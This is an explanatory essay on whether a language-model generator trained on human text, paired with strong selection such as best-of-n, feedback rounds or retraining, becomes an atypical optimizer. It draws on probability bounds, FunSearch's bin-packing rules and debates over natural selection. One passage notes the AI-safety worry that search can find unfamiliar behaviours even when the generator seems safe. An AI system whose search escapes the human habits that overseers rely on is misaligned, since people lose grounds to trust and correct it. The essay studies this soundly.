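# Whether a typical generator combined with strong selection amounts to an atypical optimizer

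## What is the argument, and what is the objection to it?

Generate-and-test is a method of solving problems in which one part proposes candidate solutions and another checks them and keeps the best. In much current AI work, a language model proposes the candidates. The model learned to write by predicting text that people wrote, so most of its proposals are ones a person would make. People disagree about whether adding a powerful check merely picks out the best of these ordinary proposals or produces a system whose solutions no longer resemble human ones.

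In a simple example, a warehouse packs items into boxes that each hold 150 units, using as few boxes as possible. Items range in size from 20 to 100 and arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each before seeing the next. Someone asks a language model 1,000 times for a packing rule, written as a short program. A second program runs every rule on the same few hundred items and counts the boxes used. The person keeps the rule with the lowest count and discards the other 999.

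### Generator, scorer and best-of-n

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole output x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

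P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A model with a fixed prompt defines a probability distribution over outputs, so asking it 1,000 times for a packing rule draws 1,000 samples from a distribution over programs. The model in this role is the *generator*. It is *imitation-trained* if its training consisted of making human-written text more probable, in which case its samples resemble what people produce. For packing, the samples would probably include many versions of BestFit, the standard rule that puts each item in the fullest box with room for it, along with some other textbook rules, some variants and some programs that crash.

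Any particular program is very improbable, even an ordinary one. If a program had 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the generator would produce that exact text less than once in a billion draws. So "typical" has to describe kinds of output rather than individual outputs. A kind is *typical* if the generator, or the people it imitates, would commonly produce something of that kind, and *atypical* if they would almost never do so.

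The *scorer* is whatever ranks the candidates. In the warehouse it is a simulator that counts boxes. In other settings it is a test suite, a proof checker, a human judge, or a second model that learned to predict human ratings. Unlike the box counter, a human judge knows how people usually pack, and may give a rule a lower score because it is strange.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n independent candidates and returning the one with the highest score. If a kind of rule has probability p on a single draw, the chance that it turns up at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is an odd rule that scores higher than all the others. Best-of-1,000 returns that rule 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single draw.

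### The argument

1. The generator's samples vary, and a few of them are unusual.
2. The scorer ranks them by a standard that owes nothing to human habit.
3. Strong selection returns extreme samples. The winner of 1,000 draws comes, on average, from about the top thousandth of what the generator offers.
4. So the whole system can be atypical although its generator is typical.

The conclusion is about the whole system and doesn't imply that the model itself has changed. *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems* (Max H, 2023) makes the general point that a program built around a model can have properties that the model lacks. A commenter there gives an example without AI, in which a gym chain's phone menu for cancelling a membership has become long and baffling, though nobody designed it that way. Staff kept trying changes, and the changes that let more customers cancel tended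 not to survive. The commenter thinks the result works better than anything the chief executive would have invented. Max H replies that managers think up obstructive phone menus on their own. The wider dispute is over the same point, since Max H's reply accepts that selection happened but denies that it led to anything unfamiliar.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a sample can have an extreme score without being strange. If BestFit were the best possible rule, picking the best of 1,000 samples would return a clean copy of BestFit nearly every time, and the system would be more conventional than the raw generator. The argument also needs the premise that some of the highest-scoring solutions are ones people rarely write. Whether that is true depends on the problem, not on the strength of the selection.

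The argument also leads people to call such a system an optimizer, which in its plainest sense is a process that reliably yields outcomes ranking high on some standard. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this: find the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and take the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. Compared with the generator's own samples, the winner of 1,000 draws comes to about ten bits. Compared with random strings of characters, almost all the work was the generator's, since a random string hardly ever runs as a program at all. (Whether the word should demand more, such as a goal somewhere inside the system, is a matter of dispute.)

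The idea is much older than language models. In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thinking as trying a series of ideas and keeping a few. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell drew on philosophers and scientists such as Alexander Bain, Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré, did not cite Darwin, and never claimed that the variation had to be random. Simonton takes "blind" to mean that the thinker does not know in advance how useful an idea will be. By that definition a language model is only partly blind, because human text contains much information about which packing rules work.

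One objection to Campbell's theory helps to show that the warehouse example assumes a fixed criterion for selection. Gabora (2013) points out that when an artist makes a series of sketches, each sketch affects the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches never compete with one another as members of a single generation. This problem doesn't arise in the warehouse example, because the box count applies to the thousandth rule exactly as it did to the first.

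### The reweighting objection

The objection grants that selection finds better answers and denies that it finds new kinds of answer.

1. Every answer that selection returns is one that the generator produced.
2. Selection therefore only changes the odds of outputs the generator could already produce. With n draws, no output becomes more than n times as likely as before.
3. An imitation-trained generator puts nearly all its probability on outputs that people would produce.
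4. So the selected answer is still a human sort of answer, and the system is the generator with its odds altered.

*Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995), a chapter of a book on selection as a general explanation, illustrates this difficulty with a person at a locked door with ten keys. Trying them all works if one of them fits, but if none does, more trying won't help. The computer scientists Newell and Simon had described the same difficulty in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined stating a problem as naming a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and warned that having the test does not give one the generator. They observed that nobody had a generator of winning chess moves, even though checkmate is easy to recognise. They thought intelligence lay in producing good candidates early, which gives the credit to the generator.

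If the odd packing rule comes up once in a billion samples rather than once in a thousand, best-of-1,000 finds it about one time in a million. Longer outputs can also require far more samples. In a simple model analysed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), where each symbol of an output contributes its own share of reward, the number of samples needed for a given gain over the average grows exponentially with the output's length. And when the generator has little variety, extra samples soon stop making a difference. Beirami and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, measure the effect of selection by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. In one of their examples, it levels off at one bit as n grows. A generator with two equally likely answers behaves this way because, once selection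 reliably finds the better one, more samples can't improve the result.

Still, the first premise is weaker than it seems. The usual way of computing token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, which it often does, the generator "could already produce" every program up to its length limit, including programs nobody has ever thought of. Cziko's example of ten keys is misleading here, because this key ring holds every key, though most are extremely rare. The objection therefore depends on how rare the good strange solutions are and how many samples anyone can draw. The third premise is also imprecise. A model that learned from the writing of millions of people can combine knowledge that no single one of them has, so it may give an answer that no actual person would have given, even if each part of it is ordinary.

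This question matters for AI safety because one reason people give for trusting a model is that its habits come from humans. Davis (2024) presents the disagreement as a dialogue in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that the danger comes from search, "the systematic discovery of new behaviors to achieve goals", rather than from a fixed repertoire of behaviours. The optimist, Simplicia, answers that training on human data has pinned down behaviour remarkably well so far. Both could be right about the same system if its generator is safe but its search is not.

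### Three ways to connect the two parts

The discussion so far has assumed that the generator stays the same across all draws. Other arrangements are possible, and the objection is not equally strong against all of them.

In one round, the person draws 1,000 rules, keeps the best and stops. The scores have no effect on the generator. This is *single-step selection*, and the first two premises of the objection hold exactly for it.

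In **repeated rounds with feedback**, the best rules from one batch go into the prompt for the next, with a request to improve on them. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) do not change, but its output distribution depends on the prompt, which now contains things the generator would rarely have written unaided. The model now acts as a *mutation operator*, altering existing candidates to make new ones, and the selection is *cumulative*. Suppose the odd rule differs from BestFit by three changes, each of which appears in one sample in 100. All three appear together once in a million samples, so a single round of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding the rule. Three rounds of 333 samples, each keeping one change and building on it, succeed about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that every change improves the box count by itself. Cziko gives the example of a thief guessing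 a four-digit bank code, where selection cannot accumulate because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

When engineers **retrain on the winners**, they adjust the weights so that the original prompt, which contains no examples, is more likely to produce rules like the winning ones. The reweighting now happens inside the generator, and engineers can repeat it as often as the budget allows. An output that was initially a one-in-a-billion accident can become common. The objection's third premise also no longer holds, because the generator no longer learns from imitation alone.

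### What "unlike a human solution" can mean

The warehouse example has a real counterpart in FunSearch, a system Google DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch evolved packing rules over repeated rounds with feedback, using millions of samples from a frozen language model. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed its best rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. Their results distinguish three claims that the phrase "unlike a human solution" combines.

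One claim is that the solution is new. This is probably true of the FunSearch rules, but it shows little, because a program full of random arithmetic would also be new. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier study of packing with these particular mixes of item sizes, and they suspect that nobody had thought the question important.

A bolder claim is that the solution beats every human one. On items of 20 to 100 units and boxes of 150, a FunSearch rule called c12 used on average 2.0% fewer boxes than BestFit. If an item of 60 arrives when one open box has 75 units free and another has 100, BestFit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill. c12 accepts only gaps of at most 7 or more than 21, so it chooses the second and leaves 40. With fewer than about 90 items, however, BestFit does better. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large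 Language Models* (2025) reports a separate test on standard benchmarks that fits this pattern. On cases of 120 items, a FunSearch rule used 5.30% more boxes than a theoretical minimum, while BestFit used 5.81% more. On cases of 250 items, the figures were 4.19% and 6.06%.

But BestFit is a general-purpose rule, so beating it doesn't mean beating a rule that a person would write for this exact problem. Herrmann and Pallez wrote such a rule, with two adjustable thresholds, and it used 0.71% fewer boxes than c12. They admit that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find it. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim and colleagues (2025) compared the evolved rules with hand-designed ones on a large set of benchmarks, and many of the evolved rules did well only on cases close to the ones they had evolved on.

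The remaining claim is that the solution is built in a way people would not choose. The best evidence for this is another FunSearch rule, c14, which takes each box's priority and subtracts the priority of the box before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez, who are specialists in scheduling, could not tell from the code why this works. They had to run c14 beside a textbook rule and compare the two item by item. They found that c14 roughly follows a plan anyone could follow, which is to fill a box exactly if possible, otherwise use the emptiest open box as long as more than about 20 units will remain, and otherwise open a new one. So a person could have thought of roughly the same way to pack the boxes, even though hardly any programmer would write this code.

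## How far can one round of selection move the output?

The reweighting objection rests on a bound that can be proved in three steps. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all the packing rules no programmer would think of writing, and let P(A) be the chance that one draw from the generator lands in A.

1. Best-of-n returns one of its own n draws, so it returns a member of A only if at least one draw landed in A.
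2. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − P(A))ⁿ, the same formula as for the odd packing rule, so best-of-n returns a member of A at most that often.
3. The chance that at least one of n events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances, so this is at most n · P(A).

The proof gives the same limit for any scorer, whether a simulator, a panel of experts or an infallible oracle, because each can only choose among the n candidates it receives.

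Suppose a generator produces a member of A once in a million draws on average. Best-of-n then returns a member of A at most 0.1% of the time with n = 1,000, and at most about 63% of the time with n = 1,000,000. (The simpler bound n · P(A) gives 100% in the second case, so it is informative only when it is small.) Reaching 63% requires a scorer that picks a member of A whenever one appears. If the scores were unrelated to membership in A, the chance would stay at one in a million for any n.

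A cleverer selection rule doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes from the supply of candidates. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, found that the number of draws needed for a selected sample to closely imitate a sample from another distribution can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions, whatever the selection rule. Suppose an engineer with unusual habits writes rules of kind A half the time, while the generator writes them once in a million. By the bound above, no selection rule can match the engineer with fewer than 500,000 samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make the same point about language models. They also prove that under mild conditions plain best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is optimal at beating the generator's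 ordinary samples.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that, if no two outputs tie, best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by exactly n · Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of the generator's outputs that it beats. With n = 1,000, the best output becomes 1,000 times as likely, and one that beats 99.9% of the others becomes 368 times as likely. An output that beats 99% becomes about 1/23 as likely, because something better nearly always turns up among 1,000 draws. Outputs that become more likely make up about 0.7% of the generator's probability. The objection is right that selection reweights the generator's outputs, but at n = 1,000 the reweighting is severe.

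### The same limit in bits

KL divergence condenses these factors into one number. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised their probability. The logarithm of n · Qⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) log Q, and for the best of n draws log Q averages −1/n. That gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. For n = 1,000 the result is about 8.5 bits, and for n = 1,000,000 about 18.5. Each doubling of n adds roughly one bit. Settling a choice between ten equally likely options takes 3.3 bits, so 1,000 samples pay for two or three such choices.

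Beirami and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though many papers treated it as exact. The derivation above assumes that the generator never produces the same output twice, but real generators have a finite set of outputs, some of them quite likely. The true divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of one over the best output's probability, which is one bit in their example with two equally likely answers.

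Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. With a few dozen samples, selection reliably finds the best of the four common outputs, a divergence of about two bits. The divergence stays there until n approaches 10,000, when the rare output starts to appear and the divergence climbs towards 13.3 bits. The formula gives a smooth curve that misses this plateau.

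How far the formula overstates the divergence depends on the task. If every output has probability at most δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is negligible when n²δ is far below one. Gui and colleagues therefore expect the bound to be nearly exact for long texts, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. It is less accurate for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues tested a prompt asking for the capital of France, the formula was already well off at about 20 samples.

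Another reason to be careful with the 8.5 bits is that they measure a change in the distribution over exact texts, while the objection is about *kinds* of output. Studies of metaphors show how different the two can be. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed the two clusters. Of its 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were spread over many other images, including 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven answers. It also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics it tested.

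Suppose a scorer likes river metaphors best. Best-of-1,000 would return a river practically every time, and the divergence over exact texts could be close to the full 8.5 bits. But going from 80.5% rivers to 100% is a shift of only 0.3 bits, so nearly all of the selection would have affected only the wording. The bound over texts also applies to kinds of metaphor, but the actual shift between kinds can be a small fraction of it.

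### What more samples buy in score

None of this measures how much better the winner is than an average draw. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares methods of computing it. One of the page's formulas gives about 3.2 for 1,000 draws. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 for 1,000,000 draws. The table lists these values beside the earlier limits.

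| Samples | Highest chance of returning a one-in-a-million kind | Largest KL divergence | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 2.0 bits | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.5 bits | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 18.5 bits | 4.9 |

Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the expected maximum by 1.7 standard deviations. Raising it by about that much again takes 1,000 times as many samples. For very large n, the expected maximum grows like √(2 log n), and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses that rate to bound what any method of selecting from n samples can achieve. The formula overestimates the expected maximum, giving 5.26 for a million samples, and DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless n is "fantastically large".

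The diminishing return comes from the normal distribution, not from selection itself. DasGupta and colleagues also treat the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far more common, and there the median of the best score grows in direct proportion to the number of samples. In packing, by contrast, no rule can use fewer boxes than the total size of the items requires, so the score has a ceiling and can stop improving altogether. Deciding whether more samples are worth having therefore requires knowing the shape of the upper tail for the task in question. More samples can also undo the gain if the scorer is faulty. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the winner's true quality falls back to the average if the outputs with the very highest scores are no better than average.

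### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always takes the highest-scoring candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a variant with a second control, a temperature λ. The variant draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ).

If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their chances of being selected at λ = 1 are 41.6%, 37.7% and 20.7%. At λ = 0.1 the chances are about 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%, and at λ = 0.01 the top candidate wins practically every time. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ nears zero, while at very high values it picks among the candidates at random, which is the same as drawing a single sample.

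For a fixed λ, more samples bring the result closer to a target distribution, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If scores run from 0 to 1, the paper bounds the KL divergence from that target at ε nats whenever λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). With 1,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, λ can be as low as 0.27, where selection raises the odds of a perfect answer against a worthless one by a factor of 41. With a million samples, the same guarantee covers a factor of about 40,000. This factor grows roughly in proportion to n, as does the bound n · P(A).

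That bound also applies at every setting of λ, since soft best-of-n still returns one of its n draws. What the dial adds is a way of holding back. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, holds back in a related way.)

### The argument from combinations

So far the bound seems to support the objection. The best reply is that the generator already produces unusual outputs, because a long output combines many choices. If a program involves 50 choices with ten ordinary options for each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible programs, and a generator that picks evenly among the options will almost always produce a program nobody has ever written. The objection's premise, that the generator puts nearly all its probability on outputs people would produce, then holds only for the individual parts of a program. The highest-scoring combination might look very strange,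 even though any programmer would recognise each line.

Something like this happens in image generation. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies a type of model that makes pictures by gradually removing noise. It shows that these models produce exponentially many new images by combining small patches from different training images so that each patch fits its neighbours. The theory predicts the outputs of trained models closely, with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

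The reply establishes that new combinations are easy to produce, but not that one round of selection finds the best one. Suppose that one of the ten options at each of the 50 choices is the best, and that the score counts how many best options a program contains. Every sample is a program nobody has written, and the average one has 5 best options. The winner of 1,000 samples has about 13, and the winner of a million has about 18. The other 32 choices in that program are no better than what the generator would have done without selection.

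In the additive model of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the number of samples needed for a given average gain per part grows exponentially with the output's length, so doubling the length squares the number. If the software instead selects one part at a time, drawing 20 options for each choice and keeping the best before moving on, it gets the best option in about 44 of the 50 choices and generates only as much text as 20 whole programs. This requires a scorer that can grade each part separately, and a box counter can only grade a finished rule. A compromise is to select after each block of text. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth of the samples.

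The reply does work when only a few of the choices matter. Suppose a strange and excellent rule depends on three particular options, each of which the generator picks 10% of the time. All three occur together in one sample in 1,000, so best-of-1,000 will probably find such a rule if the scorer recognises it. The remaining 47 choices can be anything. Each further option the rule depends on multiplies the number of samples needed by ten, so a rule that depends on six takes around a million. The reply also works if a great many different combinations are good, because no particular one has to turn up.

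One round of selection is unlikely to find a combination when one required part is rare, because a combination can't be more probable than its least probable part. If a rule depends on a trick that appears in one generated program in a million, the probability of generating the rule is at most one in a million, however ordinary its other parts are, and best-of-1,000 finds it at most 0.1% of the time. Whether selection from ordinary text could yield an alien design therefore depends partly on whether the design arranges common ideas in an unusual way or contains an idea that people almost never have. In the second case, a single round won't produce it with any realistic number of samples.

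The figure of 10⁵⁰ also wrongly assumes that the generator makes its choices independently. An imitation-trained model bases each choice on the earlier ones, much as its human sources did. A program that opens like BestFit will usually continue like BestFit, and combinations that mix different traditions are much rarer than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan makes a related point about creative work, which often depends on several decisions that have to fit together, not just on assembling "independently plausible local choices". A generator that only varies the details would produce endless new combinations without producing a new plan. The river metaphors look like a mild case of this.

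How much independence language models have over long outputs is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between tasks. The argument from combinations is sound but limited, because a large number of possible outputs is weak evidence that selection will reach unusual ones.

### What "the generator can express" means

Much of the disagreement about the reweighting objection comes from its claim that selection only changes the odds of outputs the generator "could already produce". People use phrases like this in three senses, and the strength of the objection depends on which one they mean.

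In the loosest sense, a generator can express any string to which it gives a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, that includes almost every string, so the objection is true but not very informative. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) models the generator as spreading a thin layer of probability across the whole vocabulary, including words that would never occur in the text it imitates. Sampling from that layer tends to produce unnatural text, which is why, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains, software sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability at each step. Under such a setting, any text that needs an excluded token has P(A) = 0, so n · P(A) is zero for every n.

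A more useful sense of "can express" depends on the budget. A generator can express a kind of output at a budget of n samples if n draws will probably include one. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/P(A). *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly measures access to solutions by checking which problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. The coding benchmark score pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, uses the same idea. In Schaeffer and colleagues' pool of metaphors, seven answers in 750 compared time to a shadow. Ten random draws from that pool, with replacement, would probably not include a shadow, 100 would have a 61% chance of including one, and 1,000 would almost certainly include one. In this sense the objection makes a real claim, and the claim is correct for a single round, because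 selection can only return an output that was sampled.

The remaining sense covers what a generator can produce after seeing earlier results. P(A) depends on the prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone reliably increased the variety of the models' metaphors. With feedback between rounds, the chance of generating a given kind of rule may rise from one in a million to one in a hundred. The bound n · P(A) still holds within each round, but it doesn't limit how much P(A) can rise between rounds.

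## What does evolution show about selecting from ordinary variation?

The bound on a single round does not determine how much the generator's own odds improve once it starts from earlier winners. Biologists argued over an equivalent point in the early 1900s. Natural selection, like a scorer, chooses among variants it did not make, and a group called the mutationists concluded that selection could not create anything new.

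### Selection as a sieve

The leading mutationists, the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries and the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, accepted that better-adapted organisms leave more offspring. But they thought new forms came only from mutations, meaning occasional changes in genes. De Vries wrote, "Natural selection is a sieve. It creates nothing." This is the reweighting objection, with mutation as the generator.

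*The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (Beatty, 2016) traces the dispute back to Darwin and separates two claims people made when they called selection creative.

One claim was that selection starts evolutionary change. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin imagined wolves that already differ in build and speed. Change begins when deer become scarce and the slimmer, faster wolves do better. He also imagined a wolf born with a new taste in prey, where change can't begin until the new variant appears. He cut that example from the fifth edition after a reviewer, Fleeming Jenkin, pointed out that if offspring blend their parents' traits, as Darwin believed, a single new variant would soon be diluted away. Both cases can arise with packing rules. If the warehouse switches to boxes of 200 units, a rule already among the 1,000 samples may now score highest, so the change starts with the scorer.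 If no sample suits the new boxes, the generator has to produce a new rule first.

The other claim was that selection is responsible for the variation it acts on later. The German biologist August Weismann pointed to Japanese cocks with tail feathers six feet long. Breeders had produced them by breeding from the birds with the longest feathers. The offspring varied around the new, longer average, and some had longer feathers than any bird in the previous generation. Chance still determined whether a chick's feathers grew longer or shorter than its parents', but selection had raised the average. Weismann admitted that nothing guaranteed the range of variation would move with the average. To explain why it did, he proposed a mechanism inside the reproductive cells that biologists later abandoned.

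Morgan called this the "sliding scale" doctrine and thought it was false. He and de Vries held that selection uses up variation. A breeder who keeps choosing the extreme animals makes progress until every animal carries the same versions of the relevant genes. Progress then stops until a useful mutation occurs. They added that much of the variation people see comes from differences in environment, which offspring do not inherit.

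Morgan said what would change his mind. If the survivors' offspring varied further in the direction of selection, he wrote in 1935, "a creative process appears to have been discovered". So the dispute was partly about something breeders could test. The geneticist William Castle had done such an experiment with rats that have a black hood on a white body. By selecting over many generations, he obtained some rats that were entirely white and others that were entirely black. Castle first took this as proof that selection had altered the gene for the hood, but later conceded that selection among existing versions of several genes was a better explanation. That supported Morgan's view of where the variation came from, although Castle's rats still looked very different from the ones he started with.

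### The clock collector

Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains why a population contains the individuals it does, but not why any of them has its traits. He compared it to a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can, since Sam would read just as well outside the room. The philosopher Fred Dretske made the same point with a collector who buys only clocks of a certain kind. The collector's taste explains why the whole collection is of that kind, but the clockmaker explains why any one clock is.

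Karen Neander replied that these examples treat a cumulative process as if it were single-step. Dretske's collector has no effect on what clockmakers build next. If clockmakers instead copied the collector's latest purchases each year with small changes, then after 50 years, explaining why a new clock has its particular escapement would require mentioning the collector, because without those purchases no clockmaker would have been working from a design so close to the new one.

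Much of this is now agreed. Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) reports that Sober agreed with Neander that adaptations arise from random variation through cumulative selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Razeto-Barry and Frick's middle position that selection cannot explain a trait that arises in a single mutation but can explain a sequence of changes that would otherwise be extremely unlikely.

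The remaining disagreement is about whether selection can explain an individual's traits. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, carefully states Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits rather than *the very same organism* having different ones. An organism with different parents would arguably have been a different organism, so selection among the parents determines which organisms exist but doesn't explain the traits of any one of them. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, objects that this argument relies on a flawed test of explanatory relevance, which asks what would have been true of the same individual without selection. Birch finds a more defensible test in Michael Strevens's work, and by that test selection can help explain an individual's traits.

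With packing rules, people want to know why a program of that sort appeared at all, and the answer depends on Neander's distinction. The question of identity, whether the very same program could have had a different threshold, hardly matters.

### Neander's lottery

Neander quantified the distinction with a lottery in which the player must fill each of a ticket's seven holes with the right number from 1 to 30. If the draws are independent, the chance of a full match on each try is one in 30⁷, or about one in 22 billion. (The figure printed in Neander's paper is 656,100,000,000, which is 30⁸, the figure for eight holes.) If the player instead keeps every ball that matches and redraws only the others, the first match takes about 30/7 tries on average, the next about 30/6, and so on up to 30 for the last. These add up to about 78 tries, and an exact calculation, which allows for two holes matching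 at once, gives 77.

Adding more random guessers helps much less than keeping partial progress. Arthur discusses a puzzle that Richard Dawkins made famous, a lock with 23 letter wheels. At one random guess per second, opening it would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, it takes about ten minutes. A billion random guesses can find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion guesses each could find one of about 12, which is the same slow growth that limits best-of-n.

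Repeating the selection doesn't help either if nothing new enters between rounds. Neander's example is a tube with a series of meshes, each finer than the one above. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have given the same result. Similarly, a person who tests 1,000 packing rules, keeps 100, tests those on more items and keeps ten is still doing single-step selection.

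The lottery makes cumulative selection look easier than it is because, unlike evolution, it has a fixed winning ticket, and the player learns which holes already match it. Arthur defends the model as a way to estimate in retrospect how long small changes would have taken to produce a complicated thing that already exists, such as an eye. That is a fair use of the model, but it still assumes that partial matches earn credit. The table gives the expected number of tries when the player learns less.

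| What the player learns after each try | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Which holes match, in any order | 77 |
| Which holes match, but only from left to right | 204 |
| Only how many holes match | 545 |
| Only whether the whole ticket wins | 22 billion |

The figure of 204 comes from Arthur's formula for a search that must find its parts in order. The 545 assumes that the player redraws one hole at a time, chosen at random, and keeps the new ball only if the count goes up. So partial credit can be as crude as a single total, like the number of boxes a packing rule uses, as long as the total improves a little with each correct step. With no partial credit, the player is in the same position as the thief guessing a bank code.

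### How much feedback can add

The one-round bound extends to any number of rounds. Suppose each round draws n candidates, keeps the best, and starts the next round from it. Take any path, meaning a series of winners x₁, x₂, …, x_R over R rounds.

1. By the one-round bound, the chance that x₁ wins the first round is at most n · P(x₁).
2. In the second round the generator works from x₁, and its distribution has changed to P(· | x₁). The same bound applies to the new distribution, so the chance that x₂ wins is at most n · P(x₂ | x₁).
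3. Multiplying over all the rounds, the chance of the whole path is at most nᴿ · P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_R | x₁, …, x_R₋₁).

The product after nᴿ is the chance of the same path if each round drew one candidate and kept it whatever its score. Feedback and selection together can therefore raise the chance of a path by a factor of up to nᴿ. The same limit applies to any kind of result, since its chance is the sum over the paths that lead to it. Three rounds of 1,000 samples can raise that chance by a factor of up to a billion, compared with 3,000 for a single batch of 3,000.

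This is an upper limit, and most processes will fall far below it. How close they get depends on whether a selected parent makes better offspring more likely. If the parent makes no difference, P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂), and R rounds of n samples do no better than one batch of n · R. A good parent can even make the best result less likely. If the early winners are all refinements of BestFit, later proposals may stay close to it, and a rule built on a different plan may become rarer than it was at the start.

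Whether parents make enough of a difference has to be measured in each system. Plant breeders have more than a century of records, while the evidence for language models, which can act as mutation operators on text, is recent.

### A century of selecting corn

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins, at the University of Illinois, began selecting corn for the chemical content of its kernels. He founded four strains from a single variety, Burr's White, and breeders selected one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year they analysed individual ears and planted seed from about the best fifth, in recent decades 12 ears out of 60. They brought in no outside corn. By 2005 the high-oil strain had gone through 106 generations, according to *From Means to QTL*, Dudley's 2007 review of the experiment.

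The maize variety Burr's White averaged 4.7% oil in 1896, and *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the range in the starting population as 4 to 6%. The high-oil strain averaged 13.45% in 1947, according to *Illinois chemical strains*, and 22.4% at generation 100. The high-protein strain rose from 10.9% to about 27% protein over a similar period. After 61 generations, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains was 34 times the phenotypic standard error of the original population, a measure of how much its ears differed from one another. By generation 100, the high-oil strain was about 43 of these standard errors above where it started.

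One round of selection could not have raised the corn's oil content this far. If oil content followed a normal distribution, finding an ear 43 standard deviations above the average would take on the order of 10⁴⁰⁰ ears. Real traits don't stay normally distributed that far from the average, so the exact figure means little, but no field could have held enough ears. By generation 61, both the high-oil and the high-protein strains had averages beyond anything found in unselected corn. The breeder E. R. Leng concluded that methods that let genes recombine over many generations may be especially good at reaching extreme levels of a trait.

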